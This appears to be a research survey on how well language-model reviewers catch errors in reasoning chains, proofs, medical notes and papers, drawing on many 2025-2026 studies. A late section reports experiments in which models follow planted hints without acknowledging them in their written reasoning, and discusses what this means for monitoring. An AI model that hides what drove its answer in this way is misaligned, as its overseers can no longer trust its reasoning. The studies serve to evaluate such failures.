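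Asking the same reviewer again doesn't help much. In a test with five calls per chain, the model caught omissions in 28% of calls. If the calls were independent, five of them together would catch 81% of omissions. They caught only 42%, so the reviewer missed most of the omissions in all five calls.

People also judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the verdict matched the benchmark's answer, they reported an error in 4% of clean chains and 31% of chains with an omission. When it didn't match, the figures were 27% and 48%. Omissions are probably easiest to miss when the reader agrees with the conclusion. Park and colleagues did not report whether models behave the same way.

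### What the reviewer is told to look for

Park and colleagues also compared three prompts for the model reviewer. In the generic prompt, they asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. In the second, they defined the three error types and asked which, if any, was present. In the third, they also told the reviewer to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

| Prompt | False alarms on clean chains | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
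|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Lists the error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Listing the error types in the prompt appears to improve review with no downside. Compared with that list, aiming the prompt at omissions raises detection by 11 points but also raises false alarms by 30 points. To estimate the net gain with the formula, suppose 30 of 100 chains are wrong, all because of omissions, and the author repairs half of the caught errors and spoils a quarter of the wrongly flagged chains, as before. Review then adds about 1 correct answer with the generic prompt, 8 with the list of types and 5 with the prompt aimed at omissions.

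The 79% may be too high. Park and colleagues kept a planted omission only if a model judge, working from the same error types, confirmed that it was there. This screening probably removed some of the omissions that a prompt listing those types would miss. The list also helps only with flaws that its writer thought of.

Rewording the prompt had much less effect in a medical setting. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI-drafted notes of doctor-patient consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one in which a single fact had been removed, added or altered, and used 495 of the pairs for the main tests. A model judge scored each note against the transcript. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63%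 of the time when a fact had been removed (chance is 50%).

In practice, the judge sees only one note, without the paired version to compare it with. In one design, the judge was told to check completeness as well as accuracy and to answer yes or no. It flagged 40% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the clean ones, so the instruction had mostly made it more likely to flag any note.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the reviewer first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. A version with several model calls flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean notes. A version that does everything in one call flagged 37% and 6.2%. The best of the earlier designs, which score a whole note, flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. Unlike those designs, the single call was also allowed to reason before answering, so the new procedure may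 not account for all of the improvement. It still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. The lead author works at Composo, a company that uses model judges in its own evaluations.

This remedy needs a source for the list. A medical transcript contains the missing fact, but nothing in the street lamp chain mentions installation. The reviewer would have to work out from the council's question what a net saving should include, and its list could omit installation, as the draft did.

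Omissions may be hard to catch partly because of how language models process text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a shortened copy side by side, and they still did poorly at identifying what had been removed. According to Fox and colleagues, the paper's explanation is that attention, which relates parts of a model's input to one another, has nothing to act on where text is missing. Whether people share this weakness is less clear. Park's participants did, but Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, finding a quarter to a third of each.

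### False premises

An unsupported premise can be harder for a model to notice when it supplies missing information. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to school word problems. In one problem, Jones has 14 items, but no price is given. When asked for the total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model answers that the problem contains no financial information. When asked instead for the total "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answers $42.

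When the added premise supplied a usable number, the share of responses that called the question unanswerable fell by 8 to 30 percentage points across four open models with 2 to 26 billion parameters. As Madiraju points out, $42 is a reasonable answer if the person asking is entitled to set the price. A reviewer in a multi-agent system gets its premises from other agents, which are not entitled to set them. The premise "4,000 burning hours" likewise supplies exactly the number the calculation needs.

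A wrong number can do more harm than a missing one, because the model has to redo a missing step but can carry on from a wrong value. Madiraju took worked solutions and either deleted an intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one, then had the smallest model finish the problem. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the correct answer 98% of the time after a deletion and 35% after a replacement. It flagged only about a third of the wrong values.

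Madiraju then used the models as judges, which is closer to red-team review. Each judge saw a worked solution and decided whether the answer followed. The judges passed 78% to 99% of the solutions in which he had deleted a required calculation. The largest model flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a missing step.

A judge can be right to accept a solution with a missing step if it can infer the step correctly. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example where accepting the gap is a mistake. A derivation concludes that something is controlled because it is operational and has dispensers, but omits the rule connecting these facts. Model judges accepted the step, apparently supplying the rule themselves, but a formal verifier rejected it.

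These tests used small models, and stronger ones may well do better. Instructions alone may not improve the small ones. When Madiraju told one model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

### Stronger models on scientific papers

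Scientific papers give a harder test because an error may conflict with something many pages away. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found nearly all of his first set, so he made the errors harder to find, largely by deleting text. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then caught 71, the weakest review tool caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

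Adding other models found further errors, while rerunning the same model did not. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, and Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were justified. Some may point to real flaws in the original papers.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found almost the same overall figure in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, using papers from eight fields. Their best system uses GPT-5.5 to review a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. It caught 72% of planted errors, against 60% when the same model read the whole paper with a single prompt. The gain came almost entirely from errors in the prose. The catch rate rose from 67% to 85% for flawed experimental design, from 67% to 83% for false claims, and from 60% to 70% for broken reasoning. It rose only from 46% to 47% for small mathematical edits, such as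 a flipped sign or a changed index.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found a much higher detection rate for mathematical errors than Nguyen and colleagues did. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 76% of the mathematical ones in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning. The difference may be because a third of these errors were blatant, such as an equation whose units make no sense, while Nguyen and colleagues made only small edits. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the models without extended reasoning, which probably matters for checking a derivation.

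The reviewers were weak at catching citation errors in astrophysics. GPT-5.5 caught only 18% of the errors about what a cited paper had found, because the evidence was in another document. Skepthical, a multi-agent reviewer built by Zubeldia and colleagues, must retrieve and read each cited paper, and it caught 47%. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, caught 27%; it could have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, GPT-5.5 caught 58% without looking anything up, and Skepthical caught 53%. To catch a wrong electricity tariff, as with the astrophysics citations, the reviewer has to open another document, in this case the contract, and a design that merely allows it to do so may not be enough.

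Instructions mattered here too. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors and ran no calculations. With detailed instructions and the same tools, it wrote 21 short programs to check figures and equations and caught 61%. For GPT-5.5, a concise version of the detailed instructions did about as well as the original 978 lines.

Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review unaltered papers and checked the resulting comments. For most systems, less than 10% of the comments were clearly false. This is a share of comments, so it can't be compared with the 20% of clean chains that Park's reviewer flagged. Comments about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A system that acts on mathematical objections should first test them with a calculation.

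Errors that read naturally seem harder to detect than absurd ones. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 75% of the absurd insertions in altered documents but only half of the sentences with reversed meanings. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models never detected a reversed trend in a manuscript, although one of them detected about 70% of invalid statistical claims.

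Detection also depends on the amount of text. Gemini 3.0 Pro recovered 50% of the planted errors when it received one document at a time and 2.8% when it received a large batch. With the batch, it listed invented errors in the style of the planted ones, such as a "quantum-powered toaster" that appeared in none of the documents, and did not report that it had failed to read everything. Searching the source for each quoted passage would expose such inventions.

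Sometimes the reviewer finds an error but leaves it out of its review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that investigates a paper, keeps a log and then writes a review. On 115 papers with one planted logical error each, the system caught 27% of the errors, more than the systems it was compared with. Some of its misses were errors it had logged but not included in the review. In a multi-agent system, the agent that does the synthesis would never see them.

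### Two reviews by one model or by two

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used planted errors to compare reviewers with different relationships to the text's author. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each text, 150 in total: one wrong fact, one inconsistency, one piece of missing context that was likely to cause trouble in real use, one recoverability gap and one missing function.

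Song tested ten review conditions. Each covered every text three times, for a total of 900 sessions. The table gives the average catch rate, the precision of the findings, and the F1 score, which is high only when both catch rate and precision are high.

| Reviewer | Caught | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the original request | 38% | 29% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, text only | 40% | 28% | 32.1% |
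| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | 29% | 29% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session, text only | 27% | 32% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | 28% | 26% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 24% | 34% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the original request | 25% | 31% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the original request | 20% | 35% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session, with the original request | 22% | 27% | 23.8% |
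| Claude, second pass in the same conversation | 23% | 21% | 21.7% |

True precision is probably higher than measured, because the scoring counts any genuine defect that nobody planted as a false alarm. The second pass scored worst, even though Claude had been prompted to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, and it was the only condition that differed significantly from a fresh Claude session. GPT-5.4's lead over fresh Claude and fresh Claude's small lead over review in the same conversation could both be due to chance.

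Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Fresh Claude caught 48% of wrong facts, and GPT-5.4, with the request, caught 58%. The figures were 37% and 53% for inconsistencies, 19% and 34% for recoverability gaps, 13% and 26% for missing context, and 19% and 21% for missing functions. So a more capable or simply different reviewer helped with most types of error but hardly at all with missing functions.

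Scores also varied with the kind of text. Fresh Claude had the higher F1 on code, at 41% against 37% for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 led on tutorials by 42% to 25%. Song did not test these differences for significance. Outside reviewers also made a mistake of their own, objecting that tools or features specific to the author model did not exist.

One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, neither given the original request, together caught 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two fresh Claude reviews together caught 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. In the mixed pair, the Claude review alone caught 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review alone caught 64. If their catches had been independent, the pair would have caught about 64% of the errors, so the two models tended to miss some of the same ones.

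The second model, GPT-5.4, may have helped because it was the better reviewer rather than because it was different. On the 29 texts with complete data, the mixed pair caught 57% and two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 52%, a gap that could be chance. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the mixed pair's total only to 58%.

The pair result also depends on which runs one picks. The three fresh Claude runs caught 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best of them. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs caught 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews caught 30% to 43%. Mixed pairs therefore still did better, although these combinations reuse the same few runs.

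Song worked alone, with texts from a single author model, and acknowledges weaknesses in the data. The matching program compares line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It counts a catch whenever the line number matches, even if the reviewer complained about something else on that line. In the headline run, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English while the error descriptions were in Korean, so the program may have missed some of Claude's catches. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output to check them against, and Song discarded one run because he could not confirm that it was genuine. He also recomputed the comparison on older models' verdicts about errors that models had made unprompted, and the mixed pair gained only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

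### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. If an experimenter changes 12,000 lamps to 10,000 in one line of the estimate, the next line no longer follows, and a reviewer can notice the mismatch. An agent that made the same error itself would use 10,000 in every later line, so the lines would agree.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the same review system on planted and real errors. It caught more than 70% of the contradictions that a model had planted in the main claims of machine-learning papers. On papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of an error, it raised a similar problem 26% of the time and identified the exact one 16% of the time. These results aren't directly comparable, since most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics and some of the withdrawal notices were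 vague. Even so, when people read a sample of 50 planted errors, they judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the sentences around them.

Artificial errors can also look natural but be tidier than real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's programming mistakes with those of real students. Human judges took 84% of the model-written programs for students' work and rated the model's errors as more plausible than the real ones. The model mostly made textbook mistakes with a single cause, whereas the students' errors were messier.

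Nguyen and colleagues worry that the model that planted errors in their benchmark may have chosen ones that models easily detect. They checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and found that 33 were valid, 2 were not errors at all and 5 were ambiguous. This confirms that most were real errors, but not that they are the ones an expert would worry about.

The mix of planted error types may also differ from the mix in real reasoning. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common flaw in unaltered model reasoning. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audited eight failed proofs and traced every failure to an unjustified premise treated as established. If real errors are mostly missing steps and unjustified premises, an average over equal numbers of each planted type overstates how many a reviewer will catch. Planted errors also leave out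 much of what human reviewers raise, such as doubts about whether a result is new or important.

### Catch rates by type of flaw

The table lists the main figures. Rates can be compared only within a study, because the texts, prompts and scoring differ between studies. The newest models in the studies of scientific papers date from the first half of 2026.

| Flaw | Test and reviewer | Caught |
|---|---|---|
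| Contradiction in a reasoning chain | Park and colleagues, generic prompt / list of error types | 75% / 98% |
| Invented detail in a reasoning chain | Same | 82% / 99% |
| Missing step in a reasoning chain | Same | 31% / 79% |
| Missing calculation in a worked solution | Madiraju, four small models | 1% to 22% |
| Fact missing from a medical note | Fox and colleagues, best whole-note score / fact-by-fact check in one call | 8% / 37% |
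| Numerical error in a paper | Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, astrophysics / machine learning | 80% / 91% |
| Mathematical error in a paper | Same | 76% / 91% |
| Misreported citation | Same | 18% / 58% |
| Misreported citation, with forced retrieval | Zubeldia and colleagues, Skepthical, astrophysics / machine learning | 47% / 53% |
| Flawed experimental design | Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passage by passage | 85% |
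| False claim | Same | 83% |
| Broken reasoning | Same | 70% |
| Small mathematical edit | Same | 47% |
| Wrong fact in code, tutorial or script | Song, fresh Claude / GPT-5.4 | 48% / 58% |
| Inconsistency | Same | 37% / 53% |
| Recoverability gap | Same | 19% / 34% |
| Missing context | Same | 13% / 26% |
| Missing function | Same | 19% / 21% |

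## Tests on errors that models made unprompted

Researchers can also test reviewers on mistakes that models made unprompted. They collect models' solutions to hard problems, ask experts to mark where each one goes wrong, and compare a reviewer's findings with those marks. These errors are the kind that a red-team agent would meet in use, but the experts often disagree about where an error is.

### How the benchmarks are built

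Some benchmarks record only the first wrong step of each solution. *LSR-Ben* (2026) does this because it is hard to say whether a step that relies on a false result is also wrong. If the lamp chain starts from a wrong kilowatt figure, the multiplication on the next line may still be correct.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark every step, counting a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix, because the first error is often not the one that invalidates the proof. MR-GSM8K (2023), MR-Ben (2024) and ProcessBench (2024) are earlier benchmarks of this kind, with generally easier problems.

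Experts agree much more often on whether a solution contains an error than on where it is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) reports a pilot in which six people marked the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of markers agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. In such a test, a reviewer's choice of step may therefore be reasonable even when it is scored as wrong.

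### How well current models find real errors

For the main test, Yeadon and colleagues used 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists marked most of the solutions, two models marked all of them in a debate, and the lead author settled the disagreements. According to the final marks, 107 solutions contained an error.

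Eight models then reviewed the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, catching 73% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagging 4% of the sound ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 77% but wrongly flagged 18%. The others were much weaker. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, caught 97% only because it flagged nearly everything, including 92% of the sound solutions.

On average, the reviewers flagged a flawed solution and identified the step with the error only 26% of the time. Disagreement about which step was wrong explains part of this. The figure was 38% on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the two models and the final standard all picked the same step. Even so, an author who acts on such a report will often work on the wrong step.

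Kong and colleagues tested reviewers on 888 model-written proofs at university and doctoral level. They also checked whether a reviewer that rejected a flawed proof gave a sound reason.

| Reviewer | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for a sound reason | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73% | 55% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 56% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 39% | 6% |
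| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 35% | 4% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason. The proofs are harder to judge than average because Kong and colleagues kept the ones on which a checking model gave inconsistent verdicts.

Two thirds of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps or circular arguments. Another 22% had structural errors, such as incomplete arguments. Structural errors caused only 2 of 94 failures in GPT-5.5's own proofs, so being able to avoid an error evidently doesn't guarantee noticing it in someone else's work. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms came from being too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap.

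Training can improve both the share of flawed proofs a model rejects and the share of sound proofs it accepts. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and 1,200 repaired ones. On 94 held-out proofs, it rejected 77% of the flawed proofs and accepted 81% of the sound ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 80% and accepted 63%. When the trained model read each proof eight times and a proof passed only if the model accepted it every time, it rejected 85% of the flawed proofs and still accepted 79% of the sound ones.

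There is little evidence on the newest models. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked errors in solutions with wrong answers, and a second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, confirmed 42 of 48 sampled marks. This suggests that most of the errors GPT-6 Astra marked are real, if one trusts a related model to judge them, but it doesn't show what share of all the errors GPT-6 Astra caught.

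Finding the first error is also harder than labelling individual steps when agents use tools. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 82% of steps correctly but found the first error 66% of the time. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong, and those are easier to recognise than the original mistake.

### What happens when the reviewer sees an answer

Yeadon and colleagues next told the reviewers the correct final answer. The catch rate rose by 30 percentage points for solutions with a wrong answer. It fell by 8 points for the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, though that drop could be due to chance. The reviewers seem to have improved mostly by comparing each solution's answer with the correct one. A program that flags every wrong answer without reading the steps would catch 78% of the flawed solutions here and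 raise no false alarms.

Most of the reasoning errors in responses with right answers were harmless, such as a slip that the model later corrected. In two cases, the argument didn't support the answer at all. One question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "lowers" because the amplitude falls, but the frequency falls because of the added mass. Such an error matters if the synthesizing agent reuses the explanation as well as the answer.

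A false answer lowered the catch rate far more. When the prompt presented a solution's own wrong answer as known to be correct, the catch rate was 39 percentage points lower than with no answer. Fable 5's fell from 83% to 19%. In 177 cases, a reviewer given no answer had found the exact wrong step. In 55% of these cases, the same reviewer passed the solution when the prompt included the false answer.

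The reviewers also flagged more sound solutions when the prompt gave a wrong answer as the correct one. The share flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in most of the new cases the reviewers blamed a specific step that contained no error.

This is a good reason not to tell a red-team agent what the other agents concluded. A prompt stating that three agents independently reached $720,000 might have a similar effect, although agreement is weaker evidence than this experiment's certified answers. Even official answers can mislead a reviewer. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 benchmark questions and found that 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically defective.

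### Why weak reviewers pass almost everything

Hard2Verify covers mathematics at the level of international competitions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 tried 80 recent problems, most open-ended, so a reviewer usually can't just compare the final answer with a known one. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and judged 42% of the steps wrong.

Pandit and colleagues scored 29 reviewers using balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct items a reviewer passes and the share of wrong items it flags. The score is low if either share is low. The table shows five of the reviewers.

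| Reviewer | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 90 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 85 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 75 | 84 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 73 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 28 | 2.5 |

Newer models don't always do better. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on single steps. GPT-5.4 scored 85 with the original prompt, about the same as GPT-5. With the paper's own prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74. It was usually right when it flagged a step (82% precision) but caught only 63% of the wrong steps.

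The weakest reviewers fail because they mark nearly every step correct. Llama's scores imply that it passes about 98% of the correct steps and flags only about 10% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues noticed that reviewers rank roughly in order of their ability to solve such problems, and they suggest that a reviewer needs some minimum of that ability. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern across eleven models, where better proof writers rejected more of the flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but also tended to reject more of the sound ones.

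Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, was a lenient reviewer. For example, it passed a step with a general result that had been proved for only a single input, and a proof by cases that left out one of the cases.

Errors by stronger authors were harder to find, as they were in Iyengar's tests of model-written programs. All three authors also reviewed solutions, and all three caught errors most easily in those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. Stronger authors probably make subtler mistakes, and the strict marking may add to the difference. If a weak author makes one blatant mistake early, every step that depends on it counts as wrong, and a reviewer that notices the mistake can get credit for catching all of those steps.

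### Long reasoning chains

Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before answering. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a benchmark built from 1,236 of these chains of thought. Three early reasoning models wrote the chains, which cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each chain into an average of 16 sections, and people with master's degrees or doctorates marked the faulty sections.

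Reviewers had to identify every faulty section. The best reviewer, GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F1 of 41%. It caught 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Models trained to reason at length, such as o1-preview, did no better than ordinary ones. Scores fell as the reasoning chains got longer. Most reviewers were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting poor choices of strategy.

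The test is still hard for more recent models. Wang and colleagues measured 43% for Claude Opus 4.6 with the same scoring method. Some of the shortfall may come from the annotators' labels, since He and colleagues acknowledge that subjective biases may have affected them.

### When the author reviews its own chain

He and colleagues also compared how well the three models that wrote the chains judged their own chains and other models' chains. All three did worse on their own, with DeepSeek-R1 showing the largest gap, scoring 36% lower. This suggests that models have a blind spot for their own errors but doesn't establish it, because a model's own chains contain different errors from other models' chains, and those errors may be harder to find. A controlled comparison would have several reviewers read the same chains.

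Hard2Verify partly does this, and its results are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, and did better on its own. Gemini's errors were therefore hard for another model to catch too, which may explain much of Gemini's poor result on its own solutions. Both models were more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it. Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% in GPT-5's.

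Pandit and colleagues also report that models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly, and they take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this comparison sets a low standard, because a reviewer that marks every step correct is right as often as the solver was. To do better, it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones.

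### Combining several reviews of one chain

A single review misses many errors, but Pandit and colleagues found that taking a majority vote on each step across up to 16 quick reviews by gpt-oss-20B was no better than using one quick review. Letting a model reason for longer did help, and raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 61 to 75.

Wang and colleagues had more success with three gpt-oss-120B reviewers that worked separately and then discussed their findings. The reviewers together scored 82 on Hard2Verify, close to GPT-5.4's score, compared with 69 for the best single review. The process cost about a sixth as much as one review by Claude Opus 4.6.

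The rule for combining the reviews probably explains much of the difference. Separate reviews seldom flag the same step, so a majority vote discards most of the real errors they find. When Wang and colleagues tried majority voting, the catch rate fell to between 38% and 63%. Keeping all the reviewers' findings gave most of the benefit of the discussion.

They also tested a panel of reviewers on 1,920 solutions that one model had written for 30 competition problems. The panel flagged 97% of the solutions with wrong answers and 33% of those with right answers, though some of the solutions with right answers may contain real flaws. The model then retried the problems in the flagged cases, using the panel's findings. It corrected 181 of 372 wrong answers and changed 18 of 505 right ones to wrong, so overall accuracy rose from 80% to 88.5%. Frequent false alarms did little harm here because the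 model rarely abandoned a right answer. A second attempt without the panel's findings might also have produced some of the corrections.

### Certifying some answers and declining the rest

A review system can also decline to judge. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) presents a system that certifies an answer only if every step of its reasoning passes a check. One model solves the problem, with access to web search. Another rewrites the solution as a series of states, each a list of what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Judges then decide whether the justification accounts for the entire change. If a check fails, the system attempts a limited number of repairs before declining.

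The method is meant to expose hidden premises. In the lamp chain, "4,000 hours a year" would appear as a new entry in the list. That figure isn't in the council's question and no computation produces it, so it would need a cited source. The method is weaker against a misreading of the problem. If the first state says "at least" where the problem says "at most" and the judge doesn't notice, every later step can be valid.

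On 185 expert-level problems, the system certified 105 answers (57%), of which 96 (91%) matched the answer key. Without review, the solver was right on 155 of the 185 problems (84%), so the error rate fell from 16% overall to 9% among certified answers. The system declined the other 80 problems, of which the solver had answered 58 correctly and 22 incorrectly. Declining them makes sense if a person then checks the answers, but otherwise the user loses more right answers than wrong ones.

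A simpler method worked about as well. Saldivar and Slivinski asked Claude Opus to judge each answer as a whole and to abstain if uncertain. It certified 148 answers, of which 134 were correct, also 91%. Compared with the step-by-step system, it certified 38 more correct answers and 5 more wrong ones.

However, the two methods mostly made different mistakes. Saldivar and Slivinski also had Opus score its confidence in every answer and kept the 105 answers with the highest scores. Of these, 77 had also passed the step-by-step check, and 74 of those 77 were correct (96%). Checking each change also helped with planted hidden premises. It caught 29 of 32, while a judge that read the whole proof at once caught 20.

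### What the written reasoning leaves out

These reviewers all read the author model's written reasoning, which may leave out what led the model to its answer. To study this, experimenters plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model follows it without mentioning it.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, with a wrong answer planted as a hint in the metadata around the question. They counted how often the model gave the planted answer without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. The difference was largest for GPT-5.5, at 38 percentage points, which means that on more than a third of the questions the hint led it to a wrong answer and its reasoning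 didn't acknowledge this. The difference was smallest for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3, at 3 points.

According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when models used the hint, they disclosed this well under 20% of the time.

The omissions mostly disappeared when the model had to do a calculation to decode the hint. GPT-5.5 fell to 5 points, and most models were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed such hints fairly often but almost always disclosed doing so. Dhoot and colleagues take this as good news for people who monitor models for dangerous behaviour that requires complex reasoning. It is less reassuring for red-team review, because a number that another agent has left in the context, such as the "$720,000" that the energy agent might see in an old memo, needs no decoding.

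A model may also build an argument to fit the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". An analysis of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards and produced the intermediate value 0.8 to arrive at 4. A reviewer that redoes the calculation could catch a false intermediate value. But if the energy agent picked 4,000 burning hours because that figure leads to $720,000, the arithmetic would be correct and the reviewer would have more trouble catching the error.

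A model sometimes writes down a mistake, corrects it internally and continues with the right value. The reviewer then reports a real error in the text, but fixing it doesn't change the answer.

Hints make these effects easy to measure, but models also leave influences out of their reasoning when there are no hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites cases where a model answers yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and describes others where the reasoning omits important parts of the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. It is much less clear how often this affects ordinary work than how often it occurs in the hint experiments.

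A reviewer can still judge whether the written argument supports the answer, however the agents reached that answer. But the reviewer can't tell from the text whether four agents found the figure of 4,000 hours in four separate sources or copied it from the same memo. To find out, the system would have to remove the memo and run the agents again.

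## A model reviewing its own work

A study by He and colleagues found that three models were worse at judging their own reasoning chains than other models' chains, but the chains themselves also differed, so authorship may not have been the cause. A cleaner experiment keeps the text the same and changes only whether the model sees it as its own earlier output or as something a user pasted in. Before running such experiments, researchers asked the simpler question of whether a model improves its answer by reviewing it.

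### Early self-correction experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, prompted models to answer a question, then to review the answer, and then to answer again using the review. The models received no outside feedback, and accuracy fell in almost every test. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school-level word problems at first, 183 after one round of review and 178 after two. The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording of the review prompt. Llama 2 solved 62% of the word problems at first, and 58%, 46.5% or 43.5% after one review, depending on which of three review prompts it received.

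Earlier papers had reported gains from similar procedures, but some had used the answer key to stop once an answer was correct, so review could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on the word problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, two rounds of review lowered the score from 75.9% to 74.7%. In another case, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt of a constrained writing task, the model scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

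Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding an error separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 reasoning chains that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. LLM reviewers then had to identify that step or report that there was no mistake. The best one, GPT-4, scored 53%, although people without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

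Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it rewrite the chain from that step. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, while restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%. The weakness was therefore in finding the error. GPT-4 also did badly when reviewing another model's work, so the difficulty can't come only from a model reviewing its own work.

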